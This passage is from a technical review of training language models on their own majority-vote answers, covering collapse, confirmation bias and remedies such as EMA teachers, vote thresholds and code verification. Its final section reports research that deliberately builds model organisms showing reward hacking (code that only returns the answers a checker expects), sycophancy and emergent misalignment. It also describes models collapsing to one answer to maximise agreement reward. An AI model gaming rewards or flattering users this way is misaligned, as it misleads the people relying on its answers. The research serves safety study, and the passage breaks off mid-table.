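Suppose eight responses to an arithmetic problem end in 42 five times and in other numbers three times. Responses that match the majority answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 0.625. Each response that ends in 42 is then 0.375 above average, and each of the others is 0.625 below. If all eight end in 42, every reward equals the average, and the rewards provide no learning signal.

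TTRL is a form of pseudo-labelling. As in Lee's method for images, the model being trained produces its own hard pseudo-labels, which TTRL selects by majority vote. If the model improves, so do its labels, but if it learns an error, the next vote is more likely to repeat it. TTRL also lacks the true labels and the confidence threshold that FixMatch uses.

The original gains were large. The table shows the average accuracy of single responses before and after training on each test. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

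| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Zuo and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers to the MATH-500 questions improved its results on that test almost as much as training it on the true answers. Training on one test also improved its results on the others.

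Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved only 25.9% of the problems at the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, and its responses averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% with an average of 624 tokens.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some question with probability 0.45 and the right answer with probability 0.35. The remaining 0.20 is spread over many other answers, none of which is likely to win a vote. If ties are broken at random, the wrong answer wins the vote about 74% of the time with 32 samples, 82% with 64 and 96% with 256. Because the wrong answer is the model's most probable one, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select it.

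He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated what the reward then does to these probabilities. They assume a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If the winning answer has probability $p$, the best possible response to the reward is to raise it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)} .$$

With β = 1, this multiplies the winner's weight by $e$, or about 2.72, and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1:

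| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| After 1 update | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| After 2 updates | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| After 3 updates | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

After the first update, a vote of 64 samples is almost certain to be wrong again. The right answer had about an 18% chance of winning the first 64-sample vote by luck, which would have raised its probability to 0.59. A real update moves only part of the way towards $p'$, so one lucky vote matters less and the more probable answer usually prevails. Hard labels make a classifier more confident in the same way. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proves that, in general, the most probable answer approaches probability 1 under a majority-vote reward, whether or not it is right.

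Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this problem from sampling noise. Consider a question with two possible answers, where each response is right with probability ρ. The chance that a vote of $m$ samples disagrees with the model's more probable answer is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

For ρ = 0.4, this limit is 0.28 with 64 samples and 0.006 with 256, so sampling noise disappears quickly as $m$ grows. But when the more probable answer is wrong, only noise can produce a correct label. The votes alone cannot distinguish a wrong majority from a right one.

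In an extreme case, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 for up to 240 passes. The share of responses that agreed with the majority rose to nearly 100%, even though the majority-vote labels stayed almost entirely wrong. Accuracy fell from only 0.8% to zero.

Zuo and colleagues offer a reason wrong labels may do less harm than this suggests. On AIME 2024, the initial majority-vote labels were right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true labels would have given. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so most of them differed from the wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0. If the most common answer is wrong and has a probability of 0.17, and the right answer has a probability of 0.05, the remaining 78% of responses get the correct reward. In the example with 0.45 and 0.35, only 20% do.

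Accurate rewards of this kind can't explain an improvement by themselves. When the label is wrong, training makes only wrong responses more probable, and it makes right answers less probable along with the other wrong answers. Any improvement on that question has to come from training on other questions.

### Collapse in longer training

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward on larger training sets and tested the model on separate problems. At its peak, their method roughly doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all three sets. On two of them, it matched training with true labels. On the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with true labels kept improving the model. Training for more than two passes also caused a collapse on one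 of the easier sets.

The majority-vote reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all responses to a problem agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another example, in which a Qwen model correctly calculated that a solution required 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated physics problem.

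These are cases of collapse, not just confirmation bias on separate problems. The number of training problems affects the two failures differently. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its responses to nearly every problem converged on a single answer for that problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training stopped changing the model because its responses already agreed.

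He et al. found that accuracy rose and then fell with five kinds of reward based on agreement among a model's own answers or on its confidence. Adjusting the settings changed when the fall began, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, models consistently raised their reward at the expense of accuracy.

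Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why the number of problems could matter. In Ding's simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the preference between them on problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v .$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to one problem, while $v$ is shared by all of them and could represent a general preference for a particular number. λ is the strength of this shared influence. Each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, so with more problems it takes longer to become confident about each one. The shared part receives a signal from every problem. While the answers are still uncertain, a small random imbalance in $v$ grows, and with enough problems it has time to overrule the individual preferences. The critical number of problems is approximately

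$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\big(F^{*}/F(a)\big)},$$

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, $F(a)$ is the rate at which a problem with initial confidence $a$ becomes more certain, and $F^{*}$ is the highest such rate. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. A more confident starting model can handle more problems, and above a certain confidence the imbalance never grows.

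In one set of simulations, the critical number was about 536. Above it, accuracy collapsed to 50%, the level of guessing, even though the initial majority labels were correct on 80% of the problems.

Ding also trained a small neural network to compare two sums of three digits. Collapse became more common as the number of problems grew. A version of the network that could not shift all its answers in the same direction never collapsed. But predictions about collapse based on the starting network were right in only 71% of cases, and most of the errors underestimated the risk. The theory explains a cause of collapse but does not give a safe number of problems for a language model.

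### How wrong labels can cancel out

TTRL raised a model's accuracy above that of its initial majority answers, which could not happen if training only strengthened the initial majority on each problem. In one experiment on AMC, the average accuracy of single responses after training was more than 20 percentage points above the accuracy of the initial majority. He and colleagues observed a similar effect with a reward based on the model's confidence. They trained a model on one problem at a time, using six problems for which the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. In each case, the model learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

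Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the effect of a wrong label depends on the whole batch. Each problem contributes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise its reward fastest, and an update adds up these gradients. In the batches of 64 or 128 problems they examined, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect unless other wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

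Suppose a fraction ε of the $B$ problems in a batch have wrong labels. Let $R$ be the size of the error that turns the update away from its correct direction, relative to the size of the correct update. If errors and correct gradients are about equally large on a single problem, then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

$\rho_g$ measures how strongly the correct gradients of different problems point the same way, and $\rho_e$ measures the same for the errors. The values of $R$ below assume that half the labels are wrong and that $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured for one model. If the errors have no common direction, $R$ is about 0.29 for a batch of 256 and 0.05 for a batch of 10,000. If the errors are as well aligned as the correct gradients, $R$ is 0.54 for a batch of 256 and stays at or above 0.5 however large the batch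 is.

They measured these directions in five models, scoring the same responses with true labels and with majority-vote labels. The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After correction for the random choice of problems, the cosine between the true-label and majority-vote updates was 1 within the margin of error for every model. The errors from majority voting were about as poorly aligned with one another as random rewards.

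To test whether alignment was the cause, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the true rewards, either at random or by a rule that applied to all problems. The rule penalized the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

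Values above 1 are due to estimation error. Random flips weakened the update without changing its direction, but the same number of systematic flips eventually reversed it.

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote labels and tested it on 134 difficult problems outside its training set, for which it received no reward. The initial majority was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66 (19.7%), while three of the 68 initially correct majorities had become wrong. Resampling alone changes some majorities. When they split samples from the same trained model into two halves, 7.3% of the majorities that were wrong in one half were correct in the other. The counts are small, but training corrected wrong majorities about three times as often as chance explains.

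True labels still gave better results. On the full MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with true labels. The gains in single-response accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 and 26.2 percentage points respectively. Training on majority-vote labels mostly taught the model to be more consistent in giving the answer it already gave most often, while true labels did more to make its most common answer correct.

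The agreement between updates may also partly reflect formatting. At the start of training, a third of the model's responses had no final answer that the scoring program could read. These responses get a reward of 0 with either kind of label, so training on either one teaches the model to write readable answers.

### Conditions for improvement or collapse

These findings are compatible because the experiments differ in how often the model is right before training, how hard the problems are, how similar its errors are, and how long training lasts.

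Most labels don't have to be right. In the first batch used by Wilson and colleagues, the majority was right on only 34% of the problems. But 164 of the 256 problems had both right and wrong responses, so true labels would have provided a useful signal on them, and the comparison of directions used only these problems. A model with 0.8% accuracy is in a different position. With 32 samples per problem, at least 77% of problems would be expected to have no right response at all. True labels give no signal there, while majority voting still rewards a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues' results for ordinary TTRL on AIME 2025 fit this explanation:

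| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% | 15.2% |

The 3.3% is the score of a model that always solves one of the 30 problems and never solves the others. Training on a small set can thus preserve the right answers a model already has, as it did for Shafayat and colleagues, but it can't supply right answers the model lacks.

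Difficulty matters even when starting accuracy is similar. The small Qwen model that gained 45 percentage points on the easiest MATH-500 problems gained only 17 on the hardest, where it started at 22.3%. Shafayat and colleagues also delayed collapse on DAPO by training on only the easiest third of its problems.

Training on majority answers can fail despite high starting accuracy if errors are shared. Wang and colleagues trained models on 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro test. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 43.5% accuracy and collapsed, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. One possible reason is that a model can easily make its answers match by choosing the same letter for every question. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail for a similar reason on subjects with widespread misconceptions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling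 Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, also warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

Training length may explain most of the remaining disagreement. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps of 256 problems, or 6,656 problems, from a set of 29,000. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, so their model had processed between 6,400 and 9,600 problems when its accuracy peaked on DAPO. The run with favourable results therefore ended at about the point where accuracy began to decline in the other, although the models and training sets were different.

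Errors also add up when training repeats the same problems. A wrong majority on one problem can be harmless in a batch of new problems, but in 240 passes over the same 30 problems it can push the model in the same direction each time. Wilson and colleagues found that even without repeated problems, errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than independent random errors would. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the point at which a wrong answer replaces the right one as the majority. A problem's label changes less and less often before it becomes fixed, whether that label is right or wrong.

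## Semi-supervised remedies applied to language models' own labels

Training a language model on its own majority answers is a form of pseudo-labelling, so researchers have tried the remedies that worked for images, including teacher models that update more slowly, confidence filters and a small number of true labels. A program can also sometimes check a language model's answers, which was not an option for image classifiers. Some of these remedies correct wrong labels, while others only make a wrong majority slower to become permanent.

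### Labels from a paraphrase or a slower teacher

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to separate the label from the responses it is used to reward. In the first, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every question, and the model in training answers each version eight times. The majority answer to the rewritten question becomes the label for the responses to the original question, and vice versa.

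The second uses an EMA teacher, as mean teacher did for images. The teacher answers each question eight times, and its majority answer is the label for the student's responses. The decay rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher's weights change more and more slowly. After 300 steps on this schedule, the starting model's weights would still make up about 22% of the average.

The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests after training on about 14,100 problems from DAPO, the set on which Shafayat and colleagues had observed a collapse.

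| Source of the label | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Student's own majority | 57.9% | 35.0% |
| Majority on the paraphrase | 57.4% | 36.1% |
| Frozen teacher | 58.5% | 36.9% |
| EMA teacher | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| EMA teacher and paraphrase | 61.3% | 38.9% |
| True labels | 65.0% | 40.7% |

Comparison with a frozen teacher shows that most of the gain comes from updating the teacher. During training, the frozen teacher's labels hardly became more accurate, while the EMA teacher's labels improved steadily. The accuracy of the student's own majority labels rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero. A frozen teacher works in bias-augmented consistency training because it receives a better prompt than the student. Here the teacher and student receive the same question, so the teacher can give better labels only if it improves.

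The averages somewhat overstate the EMA teacher's performance. With Qwen, it scored 94.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 87.2% for true labels. On the other three tests, the average was 46.6% with the student's own majority vote, 50.4% with the EMA teacher and 57.6% with true labels, so the teacher closed about a third of the gap between the majority vote and true labels.

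Exchanging labels between paraphrases did not prevent collapse on DAPO. A model that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to every paraphrase, so it still earns the full reward. Training was stable on an easier set, but well over half of the gain came from adding the paraphrases. Ordinary majority voting on both the original questions and their paraphrases raised Qwen's average from 58.6% to 59.8%, and exchanging the labels raised it to 60.3%.

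An EMA teacher mainly delays new errors from reaching the labels. If the student suddenly starts giving the same number for everything, the teacher's labels don't change at once, so the student loses reward. But the teacher starts with the initial model's errors and gradually acquires any new error that lasts.

### Thresholds on the vote

The usual reinforcement learning algorithm for these methods makes weak majorities especially risky. It subtracts the average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction $f$ of the responses match the label, each of them receives an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it, of

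$$\hat A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} .$$

This is 0.33 when 90% of the responses agree with the label and 3 when only 10% do, so training reinforces each matching response most strongly when the fewest responses agree.

The SCRL method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the most common answer as a label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the second most common answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 responses, that means at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five. Otherwise, the method rewards no answer as correct.

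SCRL also uses negative labels. It penalizes an answer that gets less than 12.5% of the votes if the model was at least as uncertain as usual while writing the responses that led to it. The measure of uncertainty is the average entropy of the next-token predictions. In Qwen2.5-3B's first responses to AIME 2024, entropy averaged 0.208 for right answers and 0.288 for wrong ones. On MATH-500 the averages were closer, at 0.245 and 0.272. The negative labels were almost always correct, partly because most answers that rare are wrong anyway.

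| Qwen2.5-3B, 32 responses per question | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.9% | 23.2% |
| TTRL | 2.6% | 39.4% |
| SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| SCRL without the vote threshold | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| SCRL without negative labels | 1.2% | 37.7% |
| SCRL without the entropy condition | 3.6% | 39.3% |

With the threshold but no negative labels, the method did worse than TTRL on both tests. FixMatch can discard uncertain images and still learn because it always has a loss on true labels. Without true labels, a strict filter can leave a model with little to learn from. The gain of 5.8 percentage points on AIME 2025 is also modest, since it amounts to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems.

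The threshold can also reject correct answers. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, differences in rounding split the vote among equivalent answers, and Qwen2.5-3B reached 29.5% with SCRL compared with 31.6% with TTRL. But the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 41.6% on Minerva with SCRL, compared with 14.5% with TTRL before its accuracy declined.

A further test suggests that SCRL reduces but does not prevent the loss of uncommon correct answers. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 and sampled 16 responses to each AMC problem. Before training, at least one response was correct on 67.5% of the problems. That share fell to 60.2% after SCRL and 54.2% after TTRL, although the accuracy of single responses rose by about four points with both methods.

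### Weighting the votes by confidence

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, cite Arazo and colleagues' work on confirmation bias and propose SCOPE, a method that gives confident responses more weight in the vote. It divides each response into steps at the blank lines, measures how strongly the model favoured a few tokens over the rest in each step, and averages the results. In the paper's example, a wrong answer has three votes and the right one has two, so the right answer wins if its responses have more than 1.5 times the average confidence of the wrong answer's responses.

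SCOPE also splits the responses into subgroups and chooses a label for each from its own random sample of votes. When the vote is close, different subgroups can receive different labels, so the second most common answer sometimes also earns a reward. For Qwen3-8B, SCOPE raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests to 62.2%, compared with 58.2% for TTRL and 52.5% for a method that exchanges labels between paraphrases.

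The weights help only if the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. They give even more support to a wrong answer that the model produces often and confidently.

### Whether a vote share can replace FixMatch's threshold

At the end of FixMatch's training on CIFAR-10, only 3.5% of the pseudo-labels that passed its threshold of 0.95 were wrong. SCRL's threshold is 0.375, so it can accept an answer that most of the responses don't give. If vote shares equaled accuracy, an answer that just passed would be wrong 62.5% of the time. The vote share is also an estimate, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points for 32 responses and 6 for 64.

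Training on the majority answer raises its vote share whether or not it is right, so wrong answers can eventually pass even a strict threshold. A classifier's confidence can rise in the same way, but FixMatch also trains on true labels, which counteract this.

For the same reason, the method Wang and colleagues propose in their analysis of majority-vote labels addresses only sampling noise. It compares pairs of responses, one that matches the label and one that doesn't. When the vote is close, it gives more weight to the pairs that the current model already ranks in the same order as the label, which makes the update more conservative. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

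A vote share is most useful early in training, for identifying labels that another sample might change. A developer cannot use it to estimate what fraction of the accepted labels are wrong.

### Guards against an entrenched majority

Another approach is to track how the labels change. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* followed individual problems during TTRL. Across three models, 21.6% of the problems were solvable at first but performance on them then declined, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Average accuracy can still rise, as it did for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though the model got worse on 53.8% of the problems.

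Wilson and colleagues' more favourable count came from problems outside the training set, after only 20 steps.

The paper's warning sign is the flip rate, which measures how often a problem's majority answer has changed over recent steps. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of responses while labels were still changing often, and 3.3% after they had settled. The proposed method, TTRL-Guard, adds three rules:

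1. While a label keeps changing, reduce the reward for matching it.
2. During that period, also give a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
3. If a once-contested label now has a large, lasting majority, skip some of the updates on that problem.

The paper compared TTRL-Guard with SCOPE on the same models, averaging accuracy over four mathematics tests.

| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
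|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| TTRL | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| SCOPE | 29.6% | 42.0% | 59.5% |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |

TTRL-Guard also cut the share of problems that got worse on Llama from 60.2% to 28.0%. But its rules mostly delay harm. The second rule can keep the model producing a right answer until that answer wins the vote, but it rewards a wrong runner-up in the same way. The third limits further harm after a wrong majority has formed, but doesn't bring the right answer back. It also skips problems where the model has settled on the right answer. According to the paper, the method is most useful where initial accuracy is between 30% and 70%.

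### Buying true labels for selected questions

Wrong labels seem to be the main cause of collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority answers and found the familiar rise and fall in accuracy. When they removed every question whose majority answer was wrong, training became stable. This filtering requires the true label for every question, so it can't serve as a remedy when those labels are unavailable.

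To get some of the benefit with fewer labels, they ask which questions are most worth labelling. For each question, they calculate the advantages $A$ that the responses would receive with the true label and the advantages $\tilde A$ they receive with the majority label. The gap between the two is

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2 .$$

If four of eight responses give the same wrong answer, three give the right one and one gives a different wrong answer, the gap is about 5.3. If none of the eight is right, the gap is only about 2.8, because the true label gives every response the same reward and so provides no learning signal. Buying that label would only prevent harm. If the majority is right, the gap is zero.

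With the same limited number of labels, labeling the questions with the largest gaps gave the best results. Training still collapsed when the questions to label were chosen at random or based on the distribution of answers. The choice of which examples to label also made a large difference in image classification when labels were scarce.

The true gap is unknown until a label is bought, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier uses the vote, response lengths and the model's internal activations to estimate whether a majority answer is right. A second estimates the gap for the less reliable questions. CARE then buys labels for the questions with the largest predicted gaps and drops the other unreliable ones. It keeps the majority answers for the rest, giving more weight to those it rates as more reliable. The purchased labels also train the two classifiers.

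With labels for 20% of the questions, CARE consistently beat TTRL on mathematics and logic problems and closed much of the gap to training with every true label. CARE replaces wrong labels, but only those its classifiers detect. If the first classifier rates a wrong majority answer as reliable, CARE keeps that answer as a training target.

### Estimating the bias from a small labelled set

A small labelled set can also show how pseudo-labels mislead training on average. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers pseudo-labels such as a language model's judgements about which of two answers people would prefer. Such a model may favour long or flattering answers. To estimate this bias, one can have the model judge examples that people have already labelled and compare the two sets of labels.

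Each training step combines three gradients. $g_{\text{true}}$ comes from $n$ examples with human labels, $g_{\text{pseudo}}$ from the same examples with pseudo-labels, and $g_{\text{unl}}$ from a much larger number of examples with only pseudo-labels. The update is

$$\hat g = a\,g_{\text{true}} + b\,g_{\text{unl}} + (1-a-b)\,g_{\text{pseudo}} .$$

With $a = 1$, the bias cancels out on average, which is the approach of earlier methods. However, the update then depends heavily on a few human labels and varies a lot from step to step. ABC-Align lets $a$ fall below 1, accepting some bias in return for less noise. With a very large number of unlabelled examples, the best value is

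$$a^{*} = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias in the gradient and $S$ is the noise per human label that the pseudo-labels cannot cancel.

If $S$ is 1 and the bias $B$ is 0.1, the best weight $a^{*}$ on the human labels is 0.14 with 16 human labels per step, 0.5 with 100 and 0.91 with 1,000. Human labels should count for more when there are more of them or when the pseudo-labels are more biased. The best weight reaches one half at $S/B^2$ labels per step, which is 100 in this example but about 11 if the bias is 0.3, so no single number of labels is enough for every task.

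In practice, ABC-Align adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training, using estimates from the data. It outperformed earlier semi-supervised methods in experiments that included training Llama-3.2-3B on preferences and on grade-school mathematics. Unlike CARE, it corrects the average direction of training without changing individual labels. A serious error that affects only a few examples has little effect on that average, so a small labelled set may not reveal the error.

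### Checking answers with code

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses computation instead of human labels. For each response, a second language model writes a short Python program that tries to solve the problem independently. If the program's result matches the response's answer, that response counts as several votes, typically five, instead of one. Suppose a wrong answer has 14 votes, two of them verified, and the right answer has 10, five of them verified. The weighted totals are 22 and 30, so the right answer becomes the label.

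The method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and test. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500, from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC and from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024. When the second model judged responses without running code, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 18.3%, so running code accounts for half of the gain on that test.

The check is useful but weak. The second model judged Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses correctly 73.2% of the time, but only 25% of the responses it passed were right. It passed 51.5% of the right responses. Together, these figures imply that about 13% of all responses were right, so passing the check roughly doubled the chance that a response was right. If each verified response counts as five votes, then at these average rates a right answer can overturn a wrong majority only if the wrong answer has less than about 1.6 times as many responses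 as the right one. Counting only verified responses was less reliable than giving them extra weight.

Majority answers need this correction more often on harder tests. Liao and colleagues found that the share of questions whose majority answer was wrong rises sharply from MATH-500 to AMC to AIME 2024. Earlier experiments with other models fit this pattern. About 25% of initial majority answers were wrong on MATH-500 in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, and 63% were wrong on AIME 2024 in Zuo and colleagues'. Yet verification changed fewer labels on the harder tests, with changes on 12.9% of MATH-500 questions, 10.8% of AMC questions and 5.4% of AIME questions.

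A poor checker can lower accuracy. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters did the checking, it often copied the response's answer into a program that just printed it, which confirmed the existing majority. Average accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for TTRL. Accuracy also fell below TTRL's when the model in training could run code itself with the same tool but the label was still the majority answer, with no independent check on the vote.

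### The model's own outputs compared with outside information

Suppose that on each of two questions, 60% of a model's responses give the same answer. The model's confidence and history of changes are also the same for both questions, but only one of the two answers is right. A filter based on votes, entropy or flip rates treats the two questions identically, as does an EMA teacher with the same votes. A true label can distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and so can a program that solves the problem by a different method.

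On short mathematics tests, this difference is hard to detect. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the papers on TTRL-Guard and on tool verification both report TTRL scores of 13.3% on AIME 2024 and 31.3% on AMC, which makes their results easy to compare:

| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Outside information | AIME 2024 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | None | 13.3% | 31.3% |
| SCOPE | None | 17.1% | 38.7% |
| TTRL-Guard | None | 19.5% | 36.8% |
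| Tool verification | Results of executed code | 17.1% | 34.2% |

The two methods that used no outside information did at least as well as the one that used it. Much of the possible improvement on these tests comes from giving a right answer more consistently, which requires no new information, and the code check was only moderately informative.

The result was very different on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Liao and colleagues had the second model translate each solution into formal constraints, which a solver then checked. Training with the solver's results raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, while TTRL lowered it to 48.6%.

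## What consistency training does to errors that are themselves consistent

Votes, agreement filters and paraphrases cannot expose an error that a model makes every time. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied such errors in how models treat people and tasks. They gave open models a known fault, applied consistency training, and measured whether the fault became more or less common.

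### Models with one known fault

Biologists study fruit flies because they are easy to experiment on. In AI safety research, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show one particular fault, so that they know what is wrong with it before they test a remedy. Africa and Mani used four faults:

- **Emergent misalignment** is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow task on which a model learned it. The models trained on subtly risky financial advice and then answered 56 open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
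- **Reward hacking** means earning a high score without doing the task. One test was whether a model would write code that only returns the answers a checking program expects.
- **Spurious correlation** means relying on a feature that goes with the right answer only in the training data. Here, positive restaurant reviews mentioned the ambiance and negative ones did not, and the test reversed this pattern.
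- **Sycophancy** came from about 20 arithmetic examples in which users gave a correct greatest common divisor and the model confirmed it. In the test, the users' answers were wrong.

The seven models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have only been through pretraining, and others were instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Africa and Mani trained the five smaller models with five random seeds for each fault and the two 70-billion-parameter models with one, which makes 108 organisms. Each experiment had three phases:

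1. Fine-tune a model on examples of one fault and measure how often the fault appears.
2. Have this faulty model produce pseudo-labels for new prompts, using a consistency method.
3. Fine-tune the model on those pseudo-labels and measure the fault again.

Five of the seven methods produce pseudo-labels in this way:

- Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
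- Diverse decoding generates three responses by different procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and one in a structured data format. It keeps the plain answer if at least one of the others agrees with it.
- Self-refinement writes a draft and then an improved version, which becomes the label.
- Self-rewarding writes one response, grades it from 0 to 5 and puts the grade in front of it.

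The other two, BCT and ACT, train the faulty model to treat a wrapped prompt like a clean one.

### Which faults shrank and which grew

The table shows how common each fault was after phase 1, how often consistency training reduced it, and the average effects of ACT and BCT in percentage points.

| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 (72%) | −17.2 | −17.5 |
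| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 (63%) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 86 of 173 (50%) | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 (25%) | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani give the total as 602 runs, but the counts by fault add up to 682, probably because the total includes 80 runs for ACT and BCT together, while the counts include 80 for each.

Reward hacking fell in 39 of 40 runs with ACT and BCT, but in only 72 of 135 runs (53%) with the other five methods. With those five methods, emergent misalignment fell in 64% of runs and sycophancy in 25%, so the result for sycophancy depends least on which methods one counts. The paper's significance tests treat every run as independent, but several methods start from the same organism, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the very small p-values suggest.

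ACT and BCT also seem to have damaged the models. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, average accuracy was about 52% after the five label-producing methods, 28.2% after ACT and 25.7% after BCT. This damage could have contributed to the results in both directions, because a model that has lost most of its abilities may be unable to exploit a scoring rule or correct a user's arithmetic. The extent of the damage is uncertain because the paper's MMLU scores by model are inconsistent with its scores by method.

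The next table gives the average change, in percentage points, for the label-producing methods on the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The values come from the paper's appendix. For reward hacking, the main text also gives −21.5 for diverse decoding and −9.9 for self-refinement, apparently because those averages include the 70-billion-parameter models. The last two rows are controls, which Africa and Mani ran on four of the models.

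| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
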